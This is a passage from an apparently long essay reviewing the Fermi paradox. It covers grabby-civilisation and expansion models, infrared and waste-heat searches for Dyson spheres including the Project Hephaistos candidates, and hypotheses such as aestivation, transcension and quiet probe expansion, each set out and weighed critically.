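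The model makes it hard to reconcile Reason's claims that growth is economically inevitable and that civilisations are common. Hanson and colleagues found that we can expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations become grabby. If growth is inevitable, nearly all of them would, and we should expect to be the only intelligence the galaxy has ever had.

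Treating our date as typical seems odd, since we aren't grabby and may never be. Hanson and colleagues compare us to someone on a strange planet who can tell from the way things bounce that they could jump 1.3 metres. That height is evidence about the planet's gravity whether or not they jump. The comparison is fair if we have some real chance of becoming grabby, but it gives no reason to think we are a typical case.

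The hard steps are more open to doubt. In 2025, Daniel Mills and colleagues argued that there may have been none, and that evolution kept pace with slow changes in the Earth's environment, such as the rise of oxygen. Hanson had noticed the same problem with complex cells in 1998. If Mills and colleagues are right, the gaps in the fossil record reflect how quickly the Earth changed, and we can't use them to count steps. Kipping cites their work as a reason to build a model without hard steps.

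But even with few hard steps, we are early if planets around small stars can stay habitable for trillions of years. To remove the puzzle, critics must also show that such planets are poor homes for life, for example because of stellar flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like the Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems matter little.

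Other critics question whether we would notice expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without giving off much waste heat. If so, we could infer from the empty sky a limit on how closely packed such civilisations can be, but little about how fast they move.

### What an untouched galaxy is worth

The physicist S. Jay Olson had been working on similar models since *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015), which treats expanding civilisations like bubbles in a liquid that is starting to boil. Each appears at a random place and grows until it meets another. Each civilisation has an outer front of probes, too faint to see, followed after some delay by a visible front where the conversion happens.

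This improves on the objection that Joe raised under Reason's essay, that we see distant galaxies as they were long ago. What matters is how long we have between the light and the probes. Leaving aside the expansion of space, light from a civilisation *d* light years away arrives after *d* years, and its probes arrive after *d*/*v* years, where *v* is their speed as a fraction of light speed. If conversion becomes visible *T* years after the civilisation sets out, we have

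*d*(1/*v* − 1) − *T*

years in which to see it coming. For a civilisation a billion light years away, with no delay, that is a billion years at half the speed of light, 111 million years at nine tenths and 10 million at 99%. In the last case, a delay of just over 10 million years means that nobody here ever sees anything.

The same geometry gives the share of expanders that we could see. The places from which light could have reached us since some past date fill a sphere around us. Probes that set out at that date at a fraction *v* of the speed of light would already have arrived if they started within a fraction *v* of the sphere's radius. That inner region has *v*³ of the volume, and we can't be living in a place that someone has overrun, so only 1 − *v*³ of the expanders that might have been visible can still be on their way. The share is about 88% at half the speed of light, 27% at nine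 tenths and 3% at 99%.

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) turned this into a prediction using the self-indication assumption, which weights a theory in proportion to the number of observers like us it implies. The assumption favours a universe with many civilisations, but not so many that they would already have taken our galaxy. On this assumption, the chance that at least one expander is visible is also 1 − *v*³. The expected number of visible expanders is 1/*v*³ − 1, which is seven if they expand at half the speed of light and 0.37 at nine tenths.

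If a complete survey found no expanders, that would be evidence that any expanders travel fast. Someone who had thought half and nine tenths of light speed equally likely would then assign nine tenths a probability of about 85%. The survey would not suggest that the universe will stay empty, because by Olson's formula expanders would eventually fill about 95% of space at half the speed of light and 99% at nine tenths.

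The self-indication assumption leads to strong conclusions from very little evidence, which is a reason to doubt it, and Olson himself calls it the weakest link. In a well-known objection, a philosopher who accepts the assumption keeps betting on whichever theory implies more observers, even as experiments pile up against it. Under this assumption, Kipping's model favours a universe that is about 63% full. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random pick from the observers that actually exist, the fact that we live in an untouched region is by itself little evidence either way.

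Reason finds the Great Filter less satisfying with each untouched galaxy. But we would expect untouched galaxies if the filter were strong, so each one is slight evidence for a strong filter. The filter must be stronger to explain more untouched galaxies, but the required strength grows more slowly than their number. If an expander ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies, whoever took one galaxy would probably have taken its neighbours too, so 100,000 untouched galaxies close together are more like one piece of evidence than 100,000.

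Fast expansion weakens the evidence further. If its probes travelled at 90% of the speed of light, a civilisation 100 million light years away would be visible for only about 11 million years before they reached us. Observers here would therefore almost always see natural-looking galaxies around them, however many expanders there were farther away. That natural appearance is much better evidence against civilisations that convert one galaxy and stop, since those could stay visible for billions of years without coming here.

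## Searches for converted stars and galaxies, 1985 to 2026

Astronomers have checked more than 100,000 galaxies and several million stars for the waste heat that Dyson suggested looking for in 1960. They have found many odd objects but no confirmed machinery. How much we can conclude from this depends on how much starlight builders could use without being noticed and on the temperature of their machines.

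### Dimmer in visible light, brighter in the infrared

Machines around a star can't destroy the energy they absorb, so in the long run whatever goes in must come out. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, wrote this as

α + ε = γ + ν.

Each term is a fraction of the star's output. The machines absorb α as starlight and get ε from other sources. They give off γ as heat and emit ν in some other form, such as a radio beam. Searchers usually assume that ε and ν are zero, so γ equals α. A swarm covering a tenth of a star then dims it by a tenth and re-emits that tenth as infrared light.

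A swarm's infrared glow is much easier to notice than the dimming it causes. If a swarm at 300 kelvin covers 1% of a Sun-like star, the star dims by only 1% in visible light but becomes about seven times as bright at 12 microns, because stars give off so little light at that wavelength.

Dust around young stars and between the stars of spiral galaxies absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, as a swarm of solid panels would. But dust blocks blue light more than red. Hydrogen gas glows at one red and one blue wavelength in a nearly fixed ratio of 2.86 to 1, and dust in front of the gas raises that ratio. Panels would block both colours equally and leave the ratio unchanged. Warm dust also often shines more strongly at particular wavelengths, whereas the glow from panels should vary smoothly with wavelength. Checking either difference requires a spectrum of each object, and most searches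 have only its brightness at a few wavelengths.

### The first searches

The IRAS satellite mapped nearly the whole sky in the infrared in 1983, giving astronomers their first real chance to search for converted stars and galaxies. In 1985 the Soviet radio astronomer Vyacheslav Slysh considered very cold shells, whose waste heat could reach us as microwaves. Between 1991 and 2004 the Japanese astronomers Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura examined several hundred Sun-like stars within about 80 light years, comparing their infrared brightness with that of ordinary stars. In this small sample, they found none with a swarm covering more than about 1% of the star.

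Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, searched a much larger region. In a 2009 paper, he examined about 11,000 IRAS sources for which the satellite had recorded a rough spectrum, looking for the smooth heat spectrum of an object at 100 to 600 kelvin. After he discarded the sources that other evidence identified as natural, very few candidates remained, and he considered those ambiguous. The search could have detected a complete Dyson sphere with the Sun's output within about 1,000 light years, a region that contains around a million Sun-like stars.

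James Annis had meanwhile looked for missing visible light in whole galaxies. A spiral galaxy's rotation speed predicts its brightness, since heavier galaxies spin faster and have more stars. Machines covering the stars would block their light but not their gravity, so a converted galaxy would be too dim for its speed. In 1999 Annis reported finding no galaxy dim enough to suggest that most of its stars were covered. The test can't detect slight coverage, because galaxies with the same speed vary too much in brightness, but it works regardless of the machines' temperature.

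### A hundred thousand galaxies

NASA's WISE satellite mapped the sky in 2010 at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns, far more sensitively than IRAS. Wright, who later worked out how much a Dyson sphere could compute, used it to search for galaxies full of waste heat. He and his colleagues first found that very few galaxies, if any, gave off more than 40% of their starlight as waste heat. They also concluded that there is probably no easy way to get unlimited energy from empty space. If there were, some civilisation would probably have used it, and its galaxy would glow with more heat than its stars could supply.

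Griffith and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, then searched about 100,000 galaxies. They selected objects with extreme infrared colours, removed artefacts by inspecting the images by eye, and were left with 563. No galaxy in the sample turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough to be turning more than half, including Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of dust and newborn stars.

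Natural explanations for galaxies that are unusually bright in the infrared are easy to test. Where stars form quickly, the massive ones heat the dust and then explode, producing radio waves, so infrared and radio brightness rise together. A civilisation's waste heat would add infrared without the extra radio waves. Garrett (2015), in *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample*, used this difference to weed out false alarms and concluded that galaxy-wide civilisations are very rare or don't exist.

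A search that finds no converted galaxies still sets an upper limit on how common they are. If a fraction *f* of galaxies are converted and the search would detect all of them, the chance of finding none among *N* galaxies is (1 − *f*)ᴺ. This is about e^(−*fN*), which falls to 5% when *fN* is about 3. Finding none therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, any fraction above about 3/*N*. For 100,000 galaxies, that limit is 3 in 100,000.

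This limit applies only to galaxies that use more than 85% of their starlight. For those that use more than half, the limit depends on whether the 50 candidates are accepted as natural. If they aren't, it is about 60 in 100,000, some 20 times weaker. The formula also treats every galaxy as a separate trial, so it overstates the evidence if conversion spreads between neighbours.

In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) searched for much colder machines. An engine wastes the least energy when it releases its heat at the lowest possible temperature, so Lacki considered a "blackbox", a galaxy behind an opaque screen barely warmer than empty space. The Planck satellite's catalogue of compact microwave sources contains nothing with the right spectrum. The search covered about 3 million galaxies, including those like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light years. By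 the 3/*N* rule, fewer than about one galaxy in a million is a blackbox. Lacki concluded that galaxy-wide societies "basically do not exist within the observable Universe". That conclusion is too strong, because the catalogue rules out only galaxies that are completely veiled and extremely cold.

### Looking for a few per cent

Infrared colours alone can't separate waste heat from dust, so Wright and others now model each galaxy as a whole. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) studied 129 nearby galaxies at 24 wavelengths, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. They fitted each galaxy with a model of its stars, gas, dust and central black hole, once with a swarm and once without. The ultraviolet and visible light show roughly how much starlight the dust absorbs, and therefore how much infrared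 it should give off. Any infrared beyond that could be waste heat from a swarm.

To test the method, the researchers made 11 copies of each galaxy, with simulated swarms covering from 0 to 50% of the starlight, and counted how often the model with a swarm fitted clearly better than the model without one. In elliptical galaxies, which mostly have old stars and little dust, they detected half the swarms at 4 to 5% coverage. In spirals that are still forming stars, coverage had to reach about 20% for the same detection rate.

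None of the 129 real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. For 29 quiet galaxies without a dominant black hole, the typical upper limit was 0.3% of the starlight. But in galaxies whose central black hole is wrapped in dust, swarms covering 50 to 70% remain possible, because the hot dust looks almost exactly like machinery. Cutting out the centre of the galaxy and fitting only its outer parts, where a black hole has less influence, can reduce the problem. In the one galaxy used to demonstrate this, the share of light that the model attributed to a swarm halved.

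The sample is too small to show how rare modest swarms are. The method would have detected a swarm capturing 25% of a galaxy's starlight in 112 of the galaxies, so at most 2.6% of galaxies have one. For swarms capturing 5%, it would have worked in only 19 galaxies, which raises the limit to 14.6%. The larger search by Griffith and colleagues shows that near-total conversion is very rare, but it would have missed a galaxy using a fifth of its light.

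Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used about 20,000 galaxies to put waste heat from machines at 150 to 600 kelvin below 1.7 to 2.9% of starlight. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues object that these are not limits on any individual galaxy. Huang's team cautiously counted all the infrared light as possible waste heat, but divided a typical value by the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way instead of each galaxy's own. They also left out every galaxy with the infrared colours of a starburst or an active black hole, which are the galaxies a heavily converted one would most resemble.

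### From five million stars to seven

Searches of our own galaxy have produced more specific candidates. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, combines data from WISE with data from Gaia, a European satellite that measures the distances and visible brightness of stars, and 2MASS, a near-infrared survey of the sky. In 2022 the team published upper limits on the fraction of stars within about 16,000 light years that could be surrounded by energy-collecting structures. The limits were weak except for structures covering nearly the whole star, because many young stars are wrapped in dust that gives off similar infrared light.

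Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then looked for individual candidates among about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. They applied several filters:

- **Infrared detection.** WISE had to have detected the star at both 12 and 22 microns, and about 200,000 stars met this condition. Most others are simply too faint there.
- **Shape of the spectrum.** The star's brightness at all wavelengths had to fit a model of an ordinary star plus a partial Dyson sphere. In practice this meant normal brightness up to 4.6 microns and too much beyond.
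- **Surroundings.** The team used maps at 100 microns to reject stars whose infrared might come from something around them.
- **Age.** They rejected stars that vary in brightness or show a red glow from infalling hydrogen, because both are signs of a young star that still has dust around it.
- **Position.** The 12-micron light had to come from the same place as the star, as far as WISE's blurry images could show.

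Seven stars, labelled A to G, remained. All are red dwarfs, which are smaller, cooler and dimmer than the Sun. The best-fitting spheres cover 7 to 17% of the star and have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, checked whether the stars were unusual and added three weaker candidates, H, I and J, which had failed the original test of signal strength. The stars' masses, sizes and surface gravities are normal, and spectra of five of the ten show no sign of youth. Star I has a weak hydrogen glow, but so does an ordinary red dwarf that the team observed for comparison. Astronomers have found very dusty discs around some mature stars, but those stars are larger and hotter than red dwarfs. The remaining possibilities were a new kind of disc, something behind the star, or a Dyson sphere.

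### What was behind the stars

In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to A, B and G. Red dwarfs seldom give off steady radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. In 2025, sharper radio images showed that the source near G is an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds apart at 22 microns, so the galaxy's infrared appeared to come from the star.

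The galaxy is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, in which a central black hole heats the thick dust around it. Such galaxies are bright at 12 and 22 microns but extremely faint in visible light, so when an image blurs one together with a red dwarf, their combined light can have the spectrum that the team was looking for.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked older images of the other nine stars. The 12-micron light of B is centred 2.7 arcseconds from the star but only half an arcsecond from the radio source. For C, the centre is 3.8 arcseconds from the star and very close to a faint object that is probably a galaxy. They found no convincing contaminant for D, E, F and I.

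Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) in 2025. Each has a galaxy about one arcsecond away. The red dwarf supplies about 80% of D's light at 5.6 microns but only 2% at 15 microns. A Dyson sphere at the fitted temperature would be no further from its star than the Earth is from the Sun, so at the distance of D and E, JWST would show the star and sphere as a single point. The infrared from the galaxy beside D left it more than 7 billion years ago, and the infrared from the galaxy beside E left more than 4 billion years ago.

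The table gives the best-fitting sphere for each star, from Korn and colleagues, and where the case stands now.

| Star | Distance (light years) | Temperature (K) | Coverage | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 138 | 8% | Probably a galaxy, since a radio source almost coincides with the star; the JWST programme includes it |
| B | 690 | 275 | 7% | Strong evidence of a galaxy |
| C | 720 | 187 | 14% | Strong evidence of a galaxy |
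| D | 690 | 178 | 16% | Rejected: JWST image shows a galaxy |
| E | 900 | 180 | 8% | Rejected: JWST image shows a galaxy |
| F | 860 | 176 | 17% | Open, with no galaxy found; the JWST programme leaves it out |
| G | 820 | 100 | 13% | Rejected: radio images show an active galaxy |
| H | 880 | 130 | 10% | Unclear, with a weak signal and a faint object nearby |
| I | 550 | 99 | 15% | Open, with a weak signal and no galaxy found |
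| J | 940 | 114 | 6% | Unclear, with a weak signal and two possible sources nearby |

F is the only one of the original seven candidates without a likely natural explanation. This is weaker evidence of an artificial origin than it may seem, because Ren and colleagues also found no clear sign of a galaxy near D or E, and JWST then revealed one in both cases. The lack of a radio detection doesn't rule out a galaxy near F, since only 12 of 144 known hot dust-obscured galaxies appear in radio surveys.

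In 2024, Suazo and colleagues estimated that background galaxies could explain only a minority of their candidates. They calculated that about one star in 83,000 has a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, so they expected two or three chance alignments among the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at 12 and 22 microns. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those 200,000 may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them made them look bright enough. The same odds applied to all 5 million stars would give about 60 alignments. That figure is too high, because many of those galaxies would be visible in ordinary images, and the team would have rejected those stars. Nobody has counted faint hot dust-obscured galaxies well enough to give the right number. But anyone who picks the seven strangest objects out of 5 million should expect very unlikely alignments among them.

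### What the searches could have missed

Project Hephaistos starts from stars that Gaia can detect, so it would miss a star that is completely covered. Carrigan's search is the main check for such stars. All the mid-infrared searches would also miss very hot machines. Builders short of material would want their swarm close to the star, where each kilogram of machinery can do the most computing. At 2,000 kelvin, such a swarm is brightest at about 1.5 microns, where the star is bright too. It adds far less light at 12 or 22 microns than a cooler swarm would.

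Very cold machines are almost as hard to find. At 30 kelvin, waste heat peaks near 100 microns, well beyond WISE's range, and the limits from the 129 galaxies apply only above about 100 kelvin. Lacki's search covers a temperature close to 3 kelvin, and only in galaxies whose stars are all hidden. Between about 3 and 100 kelvin, a civilisation could use much of its galaxy's light without either kind of search detecting it, although the missing starlight might reveal it. Garrett thinks cold swarms around individual stars would be bright enough for far-infrared and submillimetre telescopes to find.

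Lacki pointed out in 2019 that a search for galaxies that glow mainly in the infrared would also miss a galaxy where only the small stars had been enclosed. Most stars are small, and small stars last much longer than bright ones, so builders who wanted a lasting supply of energy might enclose only those. Most of the galaxy's light would still escape, because it comes from the brightest stars, though the galaxy's colours would be slightly unusual.

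More fundamentally, these searches detect the use of energy, whereas Reason's essay is about the use of matter. A civilisation that had turned its planets into memory and seldom erased it would need little power and give off little heat. Astronomers know of thousands of planets around other stars, so civilisations clearly haven't converted all planets. But a dismantled planet would be hard to tell from one that never formed.

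### Natural at which scale?

Reason says that everything out to the limits of the visible universe looks natural and unaltered. There is good evidence that none of the several hundred nearby Sun-like stars that Jugaku and Nishimura examined has a warm swarm covering more than about 1% of it. Further out, the evidence only limits how common swarms are on average. If all the Hephaistos candidates turn out to be galaxies, and the team could have detected a swarm covering a tenth of the star for half of the 5 million stars it searched, the 3/*N* rule limits such swarms to about one star in 800,000. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so it could still contain more than 100,000 swarms. Those swarms would also be a problem for the essay, because their builders would have started converting matter and then stopped.

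Viewing the Milky Way from outside would hardly make converted stars easier to find. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues imagined an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method to study our part of the Milky Way. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to notice. The astronomer would be confident that somebody lived here only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light years.

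The evidence best supports Reason's claim for whole galaxies. The essay predicts that a growing civilisation uses nearly everything, so it hardly matters that astronomers could miss one using 2% of its galaxy's starlight. Even slow settlers would cross a galaxy within about 100 million years, so nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or full. None of the 100,000 galaxies in the WISE sample looks full of warm machinery. The main possibilities this leaves open are galaxies full of very hot or moderately cold machines, and galaxies where the builders enclosed only small stars.

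The statement is mostly extrapolation when applied to the whole universe. Even Lacki's 3 million galaxies are at most about one in 100,000 of those in the observable universe, and astronomers see more distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues want to apply a faster version of their method to the roughly 10 million galaxies with archived infrared measurements. If it could recognise every heavily covered galaxy and found none, the limit would tighten to about 3 in 10 million for machines warmer than about 100 kelvin.

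## Civilisations that stay small, wait or cannot be seen, 2003 to 2026

Several writers accept that advanced civilisations exist, perhaps in large numbers, and give reasons why we would not see their work. Most of these reasons concern what advanced minds would want, so to pass Hart's test they must hold at all times for every civilisation and every faction able to act alone.

### Cities and empires

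In *Against the Empire*, the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković (2008) contrasted two models of an advanced civilisation. The "empire-state" spreads among the stars and keeps adding resources and minds. The "city-state" lives off its home planetary system, perhaps importing material from nearby stars, and puts its effort into computing better. He argued that a computer becomes less efficient beyond a certain size, because signals take longer to cross it, its links can't carry enough data and noise builds up.

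Signal delay is a good reason to keep each mind compact, but a civilisation could still have many minds. It could build a compact city around every star in the galaxy, each thinking at full speed and sending messages to the others. The cities of ancient Greece, which are among Ćirković's examples, founded hundreds of others around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, most of which governed themselves.

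Ćirković therefore needs to show that nobody would want the other stars. Many people who expect minds to move into machines also explain human expansion by natural selection, which rewards creatures that fill new territory and leave many young. His main argument is that a mind that can copy itself at will has no genes to pass on, and so has no reason to keep the urge to spread. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio make a similar point in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, where they imagine machines leading "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. But Hanson's reply to Bradbury applies here too, because selection can work on software minds without genes.

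Ćirković also argues that a city-state would seldom need to move, because a dead star's gravity offers at least ten times as much energy as fusion did while the star shone. A careful civilisation could therefore live at home long after its sun went out. That removes one reason for leaving, but a civilisation with enough energy might still leave to get more.

He considers his appeal to history the weakest of his arguments. City-states have been far more common than empires, of which he counts no more than two dozen. Under Hart's rule this count doesn't help him, because one expanding state is enough. Rome began as one of many cities in Italy and ended the independence of the others.

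Ćirković's best answer to Hart is a suggestion he credits to Parkinson, that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. Civilisations would then not all have to agree to stay small, as long as enough of them policed the rest. But the city-states would have to reach every would-be empire before it grew strong, so they would need forces all over the galaxy. The first civilisation in a region would have no neighbours to contain it, and it might have been alone for a long time. Ćirković notes that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than ours.

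He adds that an efficient civilisation would be hard to see, just as a well-designed street lamp sends little light into the sky. But he also defines an advanced civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its home system, and such a city would glow in the infrared like any Dyson sphere, however efficient it was. Astronomers have searched so little of the galaxy that they could still have missed many such cities. The small number of city-states, rather than their efficiency, would then explain why no one has noticed them.

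### Inward to a black hole

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposed that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient machinery until it ends in something like a black hole. He thought such an object might be an ideal computer and source of energy. It might also be a place where civilisations could merge, and a way to travel into the future, because time passes more slowly near a black hole than far from it.

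Smart compares civilisations to embryos. Chance affects the details of an embryo's growth, but nearly all embryos that reach a late stage end up with the same body plan. In his view, a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a very rare developmental failure. Hart's rule is stricter, because even a few such civilisations would face no competition for the rest of the galaxy.

The comparison with embryos also needs more support. Embryos develop reliably because they descend from a long line of ancestors whose embryos did. Smart suggests that universes may reproduce as well, and that selection among them has shaped ours, but nobody has evidence of this. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) wrote that "our destiny is density", and conceded that little science exists to test his belief that machine life is inevitable on all Earth-like planets. The hypothesis predicts that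 radio and television signals leaking from a young civilisation should reliably stop, and that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where civilisations are older and would already have gone.

Minds would still have a use for other matter even if they all ended up in black holes. The information a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so merging two equal holes doubles their combined capacity. A civilisation that computed this way would have more reason to collect stars than one that used a Dyson sphere, whose computing grows ever more slowly as material is added.

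Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, calculated how much a black hole could slow time for human travellers. Hovering just outside one would crush them, so Reiss and Feng considered ships in orbit. A ship could orbit the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way about 1,900 kilometres outside the distance at which light would circle it. Time on board would pass about a hundred times more slowly than far from the hole, and the hole's gravity would not stretch the passengers dangerously. The orbit is unstable, so the ship would have to keep correcting it.

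A civilisation with the power of a whole star could do better by moving into ships that travel so close to the speed of light that time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly. Crossing the galaxy would then take the travellers less than nine years. Nobody would return to find their friends long dead, because their friends would be travelling too.

Such travellers would have reasons to hide. At that speed, a milligram of dust would hit a ship with the energy of about 14 Hiroshima bombs. In one year of ship's time, a rival species could go from its first farms to its first rockets, which took us about 10,000 years. Reiss and Feng see this as support for the "dark forest", the idea that civilisations keep quiet because anyone who is noticed risks attack. In a comment on Reason's essay, a reader called Will recommended the same idea, citing the *Three-Body Problem* novels.

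Fear fits Hart's rule better than taste does, because it could affect every civilisation. But fear can also be a reason to expand. If dangerous rivals can appear within a year, the safest course may be to occupy their planets before they evolve, and a civilisation that already filled its galaxy would have little to fear from a young one.

### Sleeping until the universe is cold

In 2017, Sandberg and colleagues suggested that advanced civilisations might be asleep, waiting for the universe to cool because Landauer's minimum falls with temperature. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 kelvin. Its temperature will fall exponentially as space expands until, after about 1.4 trillion years, it reaches a floor of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by faint radiation from the accelerating expansion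 itself.

Their estimate that a joule saved for the far future could power 10³⁰ times as much computing is based on this floor. The Earth's mass, converted to energy then, would power about a hundred times as much computing as the whole observable universe would if converted to energy now. Most of the gain comes at the end, so starting early isn't worthwhile. Software minds could switch themselves off and not notice the wait.

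No practical machine would get the full multiplier. At the floor temperature, a machine as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues considered 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature memory errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. The background will be that cold in about 270 billion years, when the multiplier will be about 270 million.

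They saw that an explanation of this kind fails if even one impatient civilisation builds where we can see it, and that civilisations sleeping at home don't prevent this. Their answer is that a civilisation would spread over a large region before going to sleep and leave machines there to stop invaders, young species and its own members who woke early from using up its matter. The machines might enforce a ban on self-copying probes, for example. Civilisations elsewhere need not agree to this, because we would see untouched surroundings if we happened to live in one civilisation's territory.

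Enforcement is a much better answer to Hart than shared taste, but it raises the question of why we exist. The simplest way to deal with young civilisations is to stop them from evolving, and nobody stopped us, so the guards would have to limit our technology later or bring us into the arrangement. The hypothesis also assumes that the owners can keep order among themselves and hold off rivals of equal strength. Sandberg and colleagues found both assumptions hard to judge.

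They also asked how much matter the owners would lose while asleep. A typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so owners who could turn any matter into energy might let the stars shine. Collisions between galaxies eject much more, mainly dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of a galaxy's mass. Preventing one collision would take the power of 5 × 10¹⁴ Suns for a billion years.

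A civilisation could also bring matter home from distant galaxies before the expansion of space carried it out of reach. This could increase the mass of its home supercluster about 2,700 times, though it would use up more than nine tenths of the matter within reach. Astronomers could easily see either project, but they have seen neither. Any sleepers near us must therefore either be content with the ordinary matter they already have or not mind losing touch with the rest.

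### What the sleepers would guard

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that no one gains by waiting in a universe like today's. The figure of 10³⁰ assumes that a computer must release its waste into the background radiation, but the universe has many other places to put it.

They argued that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the difference between a system's disorder and the most disorder its energy allows. A hot rock and a cold rock together have some negentropy. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases random bits from a memory and moves the disorder into the cold rock, until the rocks reach the same temperature and no negentropy is left. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whether now or in a trillion years, regardless of the background temperature.

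Waiting lets a civilisation erase more bits only after everything within its reach has settled to the same temperature. By their formula, if the background then cools a thousandfold, a civilisation that waits until the end of the cooling can erase about 28,000 times as many bits as one that uses each 1% drop as it happens. Sandberg and colleagues were in effect describing that distant age.

Even then, a civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a large box, put its waste there and recover the loss later. It could keep doing this as long as it had matter to build boxes. Bennett and colleagues concluded that a cooling universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including cold, inert matter. They allowed that both sides' arguments may fail if the real background can absorb only so much waste, a limit their simple model ignores.

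If they are right, matter is still worth guarding, because it remains valuable and rivals could use it up. But a civilisation can post guards and stay awake. Guards would explain only why nobody else has converted the region. Without a reward for waiting, the owners have no reason to leave the region looking natural, and we should see their industry.

The region would look natural if its owners wanted it to. The zoo hypothesis, which Ball proposed in 1973, holds that aliens are deliberately hiding from us. According to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), the evidence leaves only two serious possibilities, that technological civilisations are hiding or that they have been rare throughout the galaxy's history. A single power controlling the Milky Way could enforce the hiding, so Hart's rule does not exclude the hypothesis there. But Reason's puzzle is about the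 whole sky, so the aliens would have to prevent conversion in every galaxy we can examine, or fake what we see.

### Small probes and modest ambitions

A civilisation might also spread everywhere and build very little. Sergey Ivliev argued in 2026, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, that this is what successful expansion would look like. The decisive threshold, in his view, is the point at which a civilisation's machines can keep extending themselves away from their home planet. It takes six abilities:

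- artificial intelligence that can plan and run long operations without supervision
- robots that can build and repair things
- the use of local raw materials
- the manufacture of important parts away from the home planet
- computers and archives that can run for centuries
- a way to launch probes to other stars

Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years short of this.

Beyond the threshold, expansion takes little energy. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would send one to each of about 10,000 target systems within 100 light years. If each probe then made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

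Ivliev thinks of the probes as insurance. Let *p* be the chance per billion years that a disaster destroys a civilisation confined to one place, *V* the value it puts on surviving and keeping its knowledge, and *c* the cost of sending backups, as a share of its energy. Sending them is rational if

*pV* > *c*.

Sending one probe a year takes about a ten-billionth of the power of a civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts, so even a very small risk of disaster would justify it. Ivliev's answer to Smart is that a civilisation could use nearly all its power for computing at home and still send a few backups. It would refuse only if it thought disaster impossible or didn't care about its long-term survival. His argument holds even if only some civilisations care, so Hart's rule supports it.

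The formula leaves out Sagan and Newman's worry that the probes might become rivals. Ivliev replies that careful owners would limit how much their probes could copy themselves and keep the power to shut them down. That would be hard to do from thousands of light years away. If a billion stations each had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever starting to grow without limit, the chance that none did would be 37%. Quiet expansion therefore adds many more parties to which Hart's rule must apply.

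Ivliev thinks the simplest conclusion from the lack of artefacts is that no old civilisation within reach of us ever passed the threshold, since this requires no secrecy or universal restraint. He doesn't claim that quiet probes are all around us, but he proposes searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive machines. This would test his idea better than any search for waste heat.

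Ivliev was partly answering Sergey Popov, who argued in May 2026 that civilisations will leave their most complicated decisions to AI, which will see no point in building a galactic empire for prestige or romance. Ivliev objects that what is rational depends on the goal. His objection also applies to Reason's forecast, in which the motive is economic.

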